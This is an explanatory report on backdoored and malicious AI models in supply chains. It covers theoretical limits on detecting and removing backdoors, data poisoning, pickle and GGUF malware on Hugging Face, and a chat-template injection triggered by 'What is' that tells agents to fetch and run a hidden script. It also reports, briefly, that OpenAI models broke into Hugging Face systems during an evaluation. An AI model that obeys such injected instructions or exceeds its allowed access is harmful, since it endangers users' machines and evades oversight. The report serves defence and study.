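A buyer who can't recognise a backdoored model might still recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
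3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random for the game to be nontrivial. If the attacker could choose both the clean and backdoored functions after seeing the trigger, the two cases could look exactly alike.

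With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by learning. The defender labels some random inputs using the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. The backdoor affects so few inputs that a modest sample usually misses them all, and the new function learns only the clean behaviour. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. The best achievable chance of winning is

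1 − Θ(dε),

or one half if that is higher. Here Θ hides a constant factor, and d is the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A more flexible class takes more examples to learn, and a larger sample is more likely to include inputs that the backdoor has altered.

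Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance of losing is at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, that is 1.5%. If d is a million, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Neural networks with billions of parameters are extremely flexible, so their d is large and the bound offers little reassurance about them.

The defender's method in this proof also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

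Their attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The attacker removes the information needed to calculate the answer for x* from the key, inserts the opposite answer, and obfuscates the result. With any feasible amount of computation, the defender can't tell that the answer is wrong, because the right one would have looked just as random and the obfuscation hides the special case. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because only one answer in 2<sup>n</sup> has changed, for inputs of n bits.

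Some classes of model, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a path of 30 tests applies to one input in 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. A tree with 1,000 possible endpoints therefore sends at most about one input in a million down paths that long. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger is almost always at the end of a long path, so the defender only has to count the tests on an input's path. This is faster than any method of learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues hope that defenders can find similar shortcuts for other kinds of model by examining how a model computes its answer.

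### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, which it compares to washing hands without checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then add the two results. All three steps are correct with probability 0.85<sup>3</sup>, or about 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new values of u, the majority answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time. Errors planted at one particular x and y do little harm, because the program almost never has to add that pair.

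The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for a customer, the user picks two random points on a line through that customer's data, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to the customer. The user repeats this and takes the median. The sampling method makes each point, taken alone, uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so the attacker can't concentrate errors where the user will look.

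This protection requires a very accurate model. In the basic version, guaranteeing an answer within δ of the ideal one requires a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables. For example, if an insurance premium depends on ten variables, guaranteeing it to within $10 requires a model that is usually accurate to within five cents. Polynomial functions multiply the error much more.

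Goldwasser and colleagues give a method for producing an entire clean model for some yes-or-no tasks. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, and the method requires every non-zero weight to be fairly large. Small enough decision trees meet this condition. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The resulting model is essentially the same whatever backdoor the attacker planted.

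All these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which a buyer can check easily. The buyer must also assume that the correct answers follow one of these simple forms, and the main proofs require uniformly random inputs. Customers' questions to a chatbot meet neither of these two conditions. No method that only queries the model can work for every task while using fewer resources than training a new model. If the correct answers have no structure, the buyer learns no more from querying the suspect model than from the same number of random examples.

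In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a simpler precaution, adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

### Attackers who control only the data

All the undetectable backdoors above require an attacker who trains the model, supplies its random numbers or writes its parameters. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web dataset can do none of these. Kaneko argues that such an attacker can't create a backdoor with the same cryptographic protection.

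Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker labels the poisoned examples according to it. If a model trained on those examples responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

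Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the triggers were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret values, added the products, and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction separated new triggers from other inputs. Guessing would score 50%.

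| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret mixture of 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models largely memorised their training examples but failed on new ones.

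This is useful mainly to a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from the logs of an attack. A buyer checking a new model usually has none. Kaneko obtained examples by trigger inversion, which worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases. When ten phrases had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also concerns working out a trigger rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor. It excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule.

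### Worst-case and observed backdoors

The impossibility theorems cover the worst case, in which a skilled attacker builds a backdoor that no efficient test would find. Most of the backdoors in the experiments came from ordinary training on bad examples, without cryptographic disguise. That is why Microsoft's scanner could find most of the backdoors it was tested on, and why its success is no evidence about a backdoor designed to be undetectable. Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

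For the insurer, the danger therefore depends on what each supplier controlled. The publisher of the 50,000 conversations controlled only data. The laboratory and the stranger who made the Spanish adapter each chose the parameters they supplied, which is the kind of control the theorems require. However, there is no known practical white-box construction for ordinary language models. A clean scan makes an ordinary backdoor less likely, but it can't prove that a model from an untrusted maker is free of backdoors, so some of the assurance has to come from how the maker produced the model.

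Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the maker prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Even this proof would miss the backdoor hidden in random features, because that attacker follows the procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer would also have to supply those numbers, get proof that the maker drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Producing the training proof takes considerably more computing than the training. Signed training records require less computing, but the buyer has to trust whoever signs them. A buyer who hires the maker for its expertise also may not know which training procedure to ask for.

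## What scans of public model hubs have found

Malicious code is easier to look for than a learned backdoor, because software can search a file for code without running it. Researchers and security companies have searched all or much of Hugging Face this way. Their counts of bad models range from five to more than 50,000, mostly because they counted different things.

### How opening a model can run code

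Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, a popular neural network library, uses it by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out, in order, to rebuild the object. One instruction, GLOBAL, fetches a function by name, and another, REDUCE, runs the function on inputs from the file. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to rebuild its grids of numbers, but an attacker can use them to fetch and run Python's exec function, which runs text as Python code. In Hugging Face's demonstration, opening such a file prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. A real attack could omit the taunt, leaving the user with a working model and no reason for suspicion.

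Some model designs are too new or unusual for the standard software, so their repositories include custom Python code and a configuration file that specifies which script to load. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run that code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. In 2026 the security company Zafran found several ways around this safeguard in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with roughly seven million downloads a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so code could get in between the two steps. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in a version released on 1 May, but older versions are still vulnerable.

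Datasets can include code too, such as a loading script that downloads the data and arranges it for training. A developer who uses one is running a program written by a stranger.

A chat template is also a program, and Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that it runs on every prompt. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the parameters. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the usual GGUF software runs templates in a restricted engine that blocks the familiar tricks for reaching the operating system. An attacker can still use a template to add instructions that never appear in the chat window. The harm depends on whether the model follows those instructions and on what the user, or an AI agent with access to the computer, does with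 the output.

### What safetensors prevents

LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI designed safetensors to replace pickle. Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed the software for them, and Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues published the results in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023). A safetensors file describes the model's grids of numbers and then lists the numbers, and it contains no instructions to run. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects a file unless the grids it describes fill it exactly. This prevents an attacker from attaching a program to the end of the file, as one did with the two GGUF files in November 2026.

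Safetensors protects only the file that holds the parameters. The model's chat template is in a separate text file, and a poisoned template still works there. The repository may also include custom code. The parameters can also contain a backdoor, since a backdoored model's parameters are as valid as any others.

*SafePickle* (2026) reports that many developers still choose pickle over safetensors. PyTorch has a safer loader for pickle files that accepts only what a model's parameters need, but it rejects 15% of files on Hugging Face, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

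### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face automatically scans every repository and rescans it when it changes. Its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes three checks. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, looks for known malware. Picklescan lists the functions a pickle file would import, without running the file. TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys, which people sometimes upload by mistake.

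Two outside security firms, Protect AI and JFrog, also examine model files for dangerous code, and Hugging Face shows their findings on its site. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, has announced that it will scan every public file with a version of ClamAV adapted to AI models.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site marks each scanned file with an "ok" or "infected" badge. A file has no badge if its scan is pending or failed. If any file looks unsafe, a message on the repository warns visitors, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. For pickle files, the site also lists the functions that the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. The documentation describes these measures as a warning and does not mention blocking downloads.

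It is unclear whether the antivirus check covers large files. *Malware Scanning* says the check covers every file, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits it to files under 2 GB. One of the infected models in November had 9 billion parameters. Even at two bits per parameter, that takes up 2.25 GB, so a check with this limit would skip the model if it came as a single file.

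### Hub-wide counts

The earliest academic census, *Models Are Codes* (2024), introduced a detection system called MalHug, which ran at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset loading scripts. Some would have given an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and others stole passwords or collected information about the system.

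Protect AI's count is far higher. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories, and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are the vendor's own figures. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That rule is defensible for a cautious buyer, but it means that the figures include many legitimate models and aren't a count of attacks. The 352,000 issues also can't be compared with the 3,000 malicious files that Protect AI reported in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024), because issues and files are different units and one model can have several issues.

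JFrog (2025) examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and reported that more than 96% were false positives. Many of these came from getattr, a Python function that ordinary models use harmlessly but that can also fetch something dangerous. At least 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog reasonably worries that people will learn to ignore the labels.

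JFrog is also a vendor, and it published its figure while launching a rival scanner. In the same announcement, JFrog says its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives". This is a different claim, because a scanner could remove 96% of the false alarms whether they made up most of the flags or only a few.

The counts also depend on what people mean by "malicious". In late February 2024 JFrog reported about 100 submissions that did something hidden and unwanted when a user loaded them, none of which Hugging Face had detected. But it considered only 10 truly malicious, according to an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg reposted as *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Most of the 100 seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. In 2025, however, JFrog criticised other scanners for not marking a model as unsafe when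 it only opened the Windows calculator, because the same method could run something worse.

| Count | Searched | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes*, 2024 | over 705,000 models | 91 malicious | 1 in 7,700 |
| *Models Are Codes*, 2024 | 176,000 datasets | 9 malicious loading scripts | 1 in 19,600 |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 (vendor's count) | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 1 in 27 |
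| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious | 1 in 655,000 |

A stricter scanner finds more attacks but can raise many more false alarms. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes one that allows only functions on an approved list, which the company drew up from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In a test, it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Trail of Bits had made the malicious files by inserting code into clean ones, so the scanner may miss some files made by real attackers, who can study the list.

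The 1% of safe files that it flagged would also matter on a hub. If malicious files were as rare as the malicious models in *Models Are Codes*, the precision formula gives

0.00013 / (0.00013 + 0.01) ≈ 1.3%.

Nearly 99 of every 100 flags would then be false alarms, even though the scanner caught every malicious model. The true precision might be higher, because malicious models are probably more common among pickle files than on the hub as a whole. The insurer downloads only a handful of files, so a 1% chance of a false alarm on each is no burden.

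None of these counts gives a detection rate for the hub, since nobody knows how many malicious files it holds. Known misses show only that the rate is below 100%. In one case, two malicious models apparently stayed on the site for more than eight months before the security company ReversingLabs reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The files were built in an unusual way that Hugging Face's pickle scanner couldn't handle. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

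### The scan of 26 November 2026

Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, about 600,000 more than Wu and colleagues had counted in February. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these repositories contained GGUF files, and ThreatRoundup reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates. The scan found five malicious repositories, all containing GGUF files, or about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories.

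The account Mir2k had published two of the five, the models with a remote-control program attached. The other three, from the account timdedid, were identical copies of a small Qwen model. Their chat template contained what was in effect a backdoor with a very common trigger, the words "What is" in the user's message. When a message included those words, the template added a fake system instruction for any AI agent with access to the Windows command line to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

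All five repositories were still online when Düzgün's post appeared on 27 November, with 2,428 downloads in total according to the post. Faisal reports that by the next day Hugging Face had disabled them and the count had reached 2,807, so the figure of 2,428 downloads before the takedown in Faisal's headline is too low. The extra 379 may include downloads by researchers who wanted to examine the files.

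The number of downloads is also not the number of victims, despite the title of Düzgün's post. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and just loading one of these models does no harm. Someone has to paste the Mir2k command into the Windows command line, or give an agent permission to run commands. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

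The scan covered every public model repository, so it has no sampling error, but its rules could have missed some attacks. Düzgün looked for hidden instructions in templates and for extra data at the end of GGUF files, and an attack hidden elsewhere could have escaped notice. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged the five repositories, so a search with those tools alone would have found none of them. The scan also covered only one site. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. The copy had the same hash as one of the malicious files.

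### Three incidents in 2026

In May 2026, the inflated download count of a fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository misled at least one journalist. Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. The attack relied on visitors following instructions to run a script, not on pickle. The Hacker News lists six more repositories with a similar script, some with the names of popular models in their titles.

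In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own production systems by exploiting the way it processes datasets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 logged events over a weekend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the models had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A hub takes a risk when it opens files that strangers upload, as does any developer who loads a borrowed dataset. Crystal Morin, of the security company Sysdig, told the magazine that monitoring for unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure revealed the intrusion. The insurer therefore has reason to open borrowed files on a machine that holds no customer data and to watch what that machine does.

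In the third incident, on 29 and 30 November, attackers posted pages on Hugging Face advertising cheats for the game Roblox. JFrog found 3,501 of them in 175 accounts, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages were Spaces, which normally host demonstrations of AI models. They sent visitors to GitHub, a site for sharing software, and from there to a false download page with instructions to paste in a command that installed password-stealing software. The attackers had also set up at least 201 model repositories, but none held a malicious model. Some had fake pages and others were empty, so a scan of model files would have had little to find.

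JFrog thinks the attackers expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and had the next one ready. Düzgün's scan missed this batch because it took place three days before the pages appeared and covered models rather than Spaces. Occasional scans will miss most attacks this brief, however good the scanner is.

Removing a malicious repository may not stop its creator. Earlier in 2026, attackers used Hugging Face to store Android malware. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that the same code reappeared under a new name soon after it was removed.

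### Backdoors in the parameters

All these scans check files for code or hidden instructions, not for behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned data. Detecting that behaviour requires backdoor scanners, which researchers have tried mainly on models they poisoned themselves. Finding five malicious repositories among 3.27 million is therefore no evidence that backdoored models are rare. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents could be stored in a safetensors file with a harmless template and get an "ok" badge from every scanner on the site.

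GGUF files make this harder to check. Most hold a compressed version of a model, with each parameter rounded so that it takes fewer bits. *Mind the Gap* shows that an attacker can exploit the rounding by training a model to behave normally at full precision but maliciously after compression. The attack worked on three language models, in tests that covered nine types of GGUF compression. Someone who tested only the original model before deploying the compressed one would miss the malicious behavior, and searching either file for code would not reveal it.

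### Who pays for scanning and who answers for a miss

Hugging Face users get scan warnings for free. Hugging Face runs its own checks with free tools, and partner companies contribute scans that also advertise their products. Protect AI and JFrog sell products that can block downloads as well. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, offers automatic blocking, and JFrog's service sits between a company and the hub and stops high-risk models. Protect AI also pays bounties for reports of new ways to attack through model files, and had received over 200 reports by April 2025.

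This arrangement may give the hub more scanning, but the companies that publish the counts profit from concern about the threat. Protect AI's count is by far the highest in the table and the only one from a company that sells a scanner.

When a scanner misses something, Hugging Face puts the responsibility on the user. *Pickle Scanning* warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that users must judge for themselves whether a file is safe. Hugging Face took a similar position on chat templates. In June 2025 Pillar Security, an AI security company, told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, that attackers could hide instructions in GGUF templates. According to TechIntelPro's summary of Pillar's account, both replied that they didn't class this as a direct vulnerability and left users to vet their own models. Seventeen months later, Düzgün found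 the method in use on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face acts on reports, and it disabled the five repositories within about a day of Düzgün's post. But disabling a repository doesn't delete the copies people already have. If the insurer's engineer had downloaded one of the Mir2k models, the file would still be on the company's machines, possibly under another name. KIberblick advises looking for it by comparing the hashes of all stored models with those Düzgün published, which helps only if somebody at the company has heard about the attack.

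## What developers check and what suppliers document

Hugging Face leaves users to judge whether a file is safe. In surveys and interviews published since 2020, developers describe testing whether a third-party model performs its task well and mostly trusting the supplier for the rest. None of these studies measured how often anyone tests third-party data or models for contamination.

### What developers worry about

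Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Only two built their machine-learning systems from scratch, and the rest used other companies' toolkits or online services. Many security specialists assumed that somebody had already tested the popular toolkits against attacks, because large companies such as Google and Facebook had published them. One respondent whose organisation rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to protect machine-learning systems.

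Ten organisations told researchers that poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and four chose backdoored models. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although the researchers' list cited the same paper as an example of both a backdoored model and a supply-chain attack. Each organisation could name only one attack, so they didn't necessarily think their suppliers were safe. Official advice has since become more explicit. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, warns that attackers can tamper with third-party models and data, and that adapters shared on hubs bring new risks.

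In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had seen somebody circumvent an AI system at work, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five described poisoning, one of them only vaguely. In the other case, employees of a partner that supplied the company's labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Another participant described similar damage without an attacker. A badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate the training data, and the new model performed worse than the old one.

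Participants who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data (14 answers). Others doubted that anyone would bother to attack (eight) or relied on people at the company to curate the data (five). Keeping outsiders away is a good defence for a company that collects its own data, such as one participant's employer, which ran its own clinical studies. It doesn't protect the insurer, because its 50,000 conversations came from outsiders.

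For their follow-up study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. They concluded that academic studies of poisoning assumed an attacker could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2023, because the later pretraining experiments showed that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model even when they are a tiny share of its training data.

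More recent work has not filled the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports interviews with industry professionals, modeled on the study by Kumar and colleagues. Its four hypotheses covered people's backgrounds, how they learn about attacks, company security policies, and factors such as time and money. None covered testing third-party datasets or pretrained models.

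### How engineers choose a model

The closest look at what developers actually check is *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), which includes interviews with 12 engineers who had published models on Hugging Face. The engineers described similar routines, in which they decided whether to reuse a model at all, picked candidates, tried them on their own task, and deployed the one that performed best.

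In the trial, engineers would download a few models, fine-tune them and compare their accuracy, speed and size. A backdoored model can match a clean one on all three. For anything the trial couldn't measure, the engineers relied on reputation. They commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed those companies had cleaned their datasets carefully. Most also treated popularity as a sign that other people trusted a model. The false Privacy Filter would have looked good by that standard because its download count was inflated.

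Ten of the 12 interviewees complained that model pages left out important details, and nine complained that models often didn't perform as claimed. Two said they had sometimes followed the published steps with the same data, and even the same hardware, without getting the claimed results. Only three raised security or privacy risks. One interviewee pointed out that most training logs are missing, so a user can't tell what produced a model or rule out a backdoor.

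These numbers are not enough to estimate an industry-wide rate. The 12 engineers weren't a random sample, because the researchers approached the people who had contributed the most models to the hub and interviewed those who agreed to talk. Even in a random sample of all engineers, three out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 5% to 57%.

Larger surveys have a different weakness, because respondents may report concern about any threat the questionnaire mentions. Grosse and colleagues tested this in their 2022 survey by including an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

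### Whose job it is

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about the harm their work might do. The interviews covered harm in general, not contamination in particular. Most engineers recognised that harm was possible but thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

One engineer built translation demonstrations from an open-source framework and existing models. He said his team didn't take full responsibility for the framework because it belonged to an open-source project, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put the translation service into use. Most downstream developers are in the same position, between suppliers and customers. Another engineer said he had no time for such questions in his working week because none of his superiors had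 told him to worry about them.

Developers who are willing to check a dataset may still lack the information they need. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know how the X-ray machine had produced the pictures in his dataset, so he couldn't judge its limitations. But inspecting the data can reveal problems. One engineer watched the videos a client had supplied for "object tracking" and saw that the system would record the breaks of garment workers on 15-hour days. Her team delayed the project until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who inspected the data.

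In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations that make, sell or use products based on language models, and found the same pattern. Some customers trusted a model because they had a long relationship with the company that sold it. A product manager at one customer admitted this and wondered whether their own company should verify as well as trust. Five others were reassured that another company already used the service or trusted its provider. If every customer reasons this way, they may all be relying on tests that nobody has run.

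Suppliers made similar assumptions about their customers. A product manager at a provider said problems went unaddressed because of a belief that any problem was "someone else's problem down the line". The supply chains in the study often involved more than five organisations and at least 20 people, too many for anyone to know what all the others had checked.

Some organisations had formal checks. At one provider, a governance board had to approve every application built on an AI component. Six participants said their employers had slowly introduced measures such as review boards, ethics training and procedures for looking after data. However, one participant doubted that the staff responsible for data could do the job properly at the speed expected of them.

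The study shows how trust can replace checking, but its sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Of the 71 participants, 34 worked for a single provider, and the researchers found many of the others through their professional contacts.

### Signing a model

A developer who does want to check a supplier needs something to check against. One option is a signed model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a signing tool for models in 2025. The procedure has four steps:

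1. The supplier's software calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and the chat template as well as the parameters.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, and the supplier signs the list with a secret key.
3. The supplier publishes the signed list with the model.
4. The buyer's software checks the signature with the supplier's public key, recalculates the hash of each downloaded file, and compares the results with the list.

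Signing a file is safer than publishing its hash on the download page, because an attacker who takes over the page can replace both the file and the hash but can't forge the signature. The buyer still has to get the right public key from a trusted source, or use a service that links signatures to known accounts.

A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are clean. If OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter, a buyer who looked for that signature would have spotted the imitation. But the Mir2k account published its own malicious models in November 2026, and could have given them valid signatures.

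Signatures also can't reveal what went into a model. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that signing is probably not enough, because some models learn from other models' answers and can pick up poison that way. It adds that standard procedures don't cover insiders, or attackers who use a trusted name to alter an existing dataset. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing so that platforms for AI-written software can identify exactly which version of a model they are running. It also proposes that researchers measure how much an attacker with a given number of training samples can change a model's code. Such measurements could help suppliers show, before release, that a model resists poisoning.

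Once the insurer fine-tunes the model and merges in the Spanish adapter, the hashes no longer match the laboratory's list, which breaks the chain of signatures. The insurer then has to sign the merged assistant itself and keep a record of what it started from.

A company that rents a model over the internet gets no files to verify, and the supplier can change the model at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no public list of changes and no way to go back to the earlier version.

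### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product, as a food label lists ingredients. Software companies already use them to find out which of their programs contain a faulty library. Two common formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models and datasets. Because the formats are standardised, a program can search thousands of these lists at once. The insurer's might contain the following:

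| Component | Supplier | Identified by | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The laboratory | Version number and file hashes | Web text, probably not itemised |
| 50,000 conversations | The dataset's publisher | Download date and hash | Sources and labelling method, if the publisher recorded them |
| Spanish adapter | A stranger's account on the hub | File hash | A named base model and unknown training data |
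| Merged assistant | The insurer | Its own hash and signature | The three components above |

If someone later finds poison in the conversations, the insurer can search the list for the dataset's hash and learn within minutes that the assistant was built with that dataset. Without a list, the insurer would depend on an engineer remembering where the data came from. The list wouldn't have warned the insurer beforehand, because a publisher who doesn't know about the poison would describe the dataset in good faith.

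The last column is also the hardest to fill in and to verify. Software engineers use frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto to produce signed records of how a program was built. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these can't represent the history of an AI model, because a model may have several parent models, different organisations may have carried out the steps, and repeating a step doesn't give the same result. A signed statement that a laboratory trained a model on certain data is therefore still an unverified claim by the laboratory.

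### Dataset records

Good dataset documentation explains where the examples came from, how the publisher chose and cleaned them, who labelled them, and what licence applies. These details help a tester decide where to look. If the insurer knew that 2,000 of its conversations came from an open web form and the rest from a company's call centre, it could check those 2,000 first.

The description has to apply to a particular version of the data. A supplier may change its cleaning methods, or a web crawler may start treating duplicates differently, and either change alters the dataset without any announcement. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a developer can reconstruct what happened only if its software recorded the source and the source's condition when the data was collected. The properties of labelled data also depend on who the labellers were, what instructions they were given, and how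 the publisher settled disagreements. Programs such as DVC and lakeFS save a fixed snapshot of a dataset, so a developer can return to exactly what it used for training. Keeping such a snapshot costs the insurer little more than the disk space, and the insurer would still have the evidence if the publisher deleted or replaced the conversations.

### How complete the records are

Jiang and colleagues copied 63,182 model repositories from Hugging Face in August 2022 to measure what model publishers documented. Only 132 (0.21%) had signed commits. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and signing it shows who made the change. An OpenSSF signature covers a whole release. Of the 6,243 organisations on the site, 199 (3.2%) had proved to Hugging Face that they controlled the web domain associated with their name, which gave visitors evidence that the name was genuine.

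Few models had performance claims that software could read. In the best-documented category, models that label individual words, 17% had them. In a mixed group of 26,192 models, only 12 did. One version of SpanBERT, a language model, had no model card, though it was the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 6.9 million downloads a month. An engineer interviewed for the study blamed Hugging Face for not requiring documentation when people upload models.

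These figures are old. The hub had about 50 times as many model repositories by November 2026, and signing may have become more or less common since OpenSSF released its tool. There is stronger evidence that suppliers rarely disclose training data, since the analysis of 159,000 models mentioned earlier found that they disclosed the training datasets for only 14%.

When a record exists, it may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, audited the licences of well over a thousand text datasets and found that popular hosting sites frequently omitted a dataset's licence or listed the wrong one. This can happen when somebody combines several datasets and publishes the collection under a single new licence, which may be more permissive than the original licences. A developer who relies on the new licence can then unknowingly break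 the original terms. Checking means tracing each part of the collection back to its first publisher, which takes far longer than reading the listed licence.

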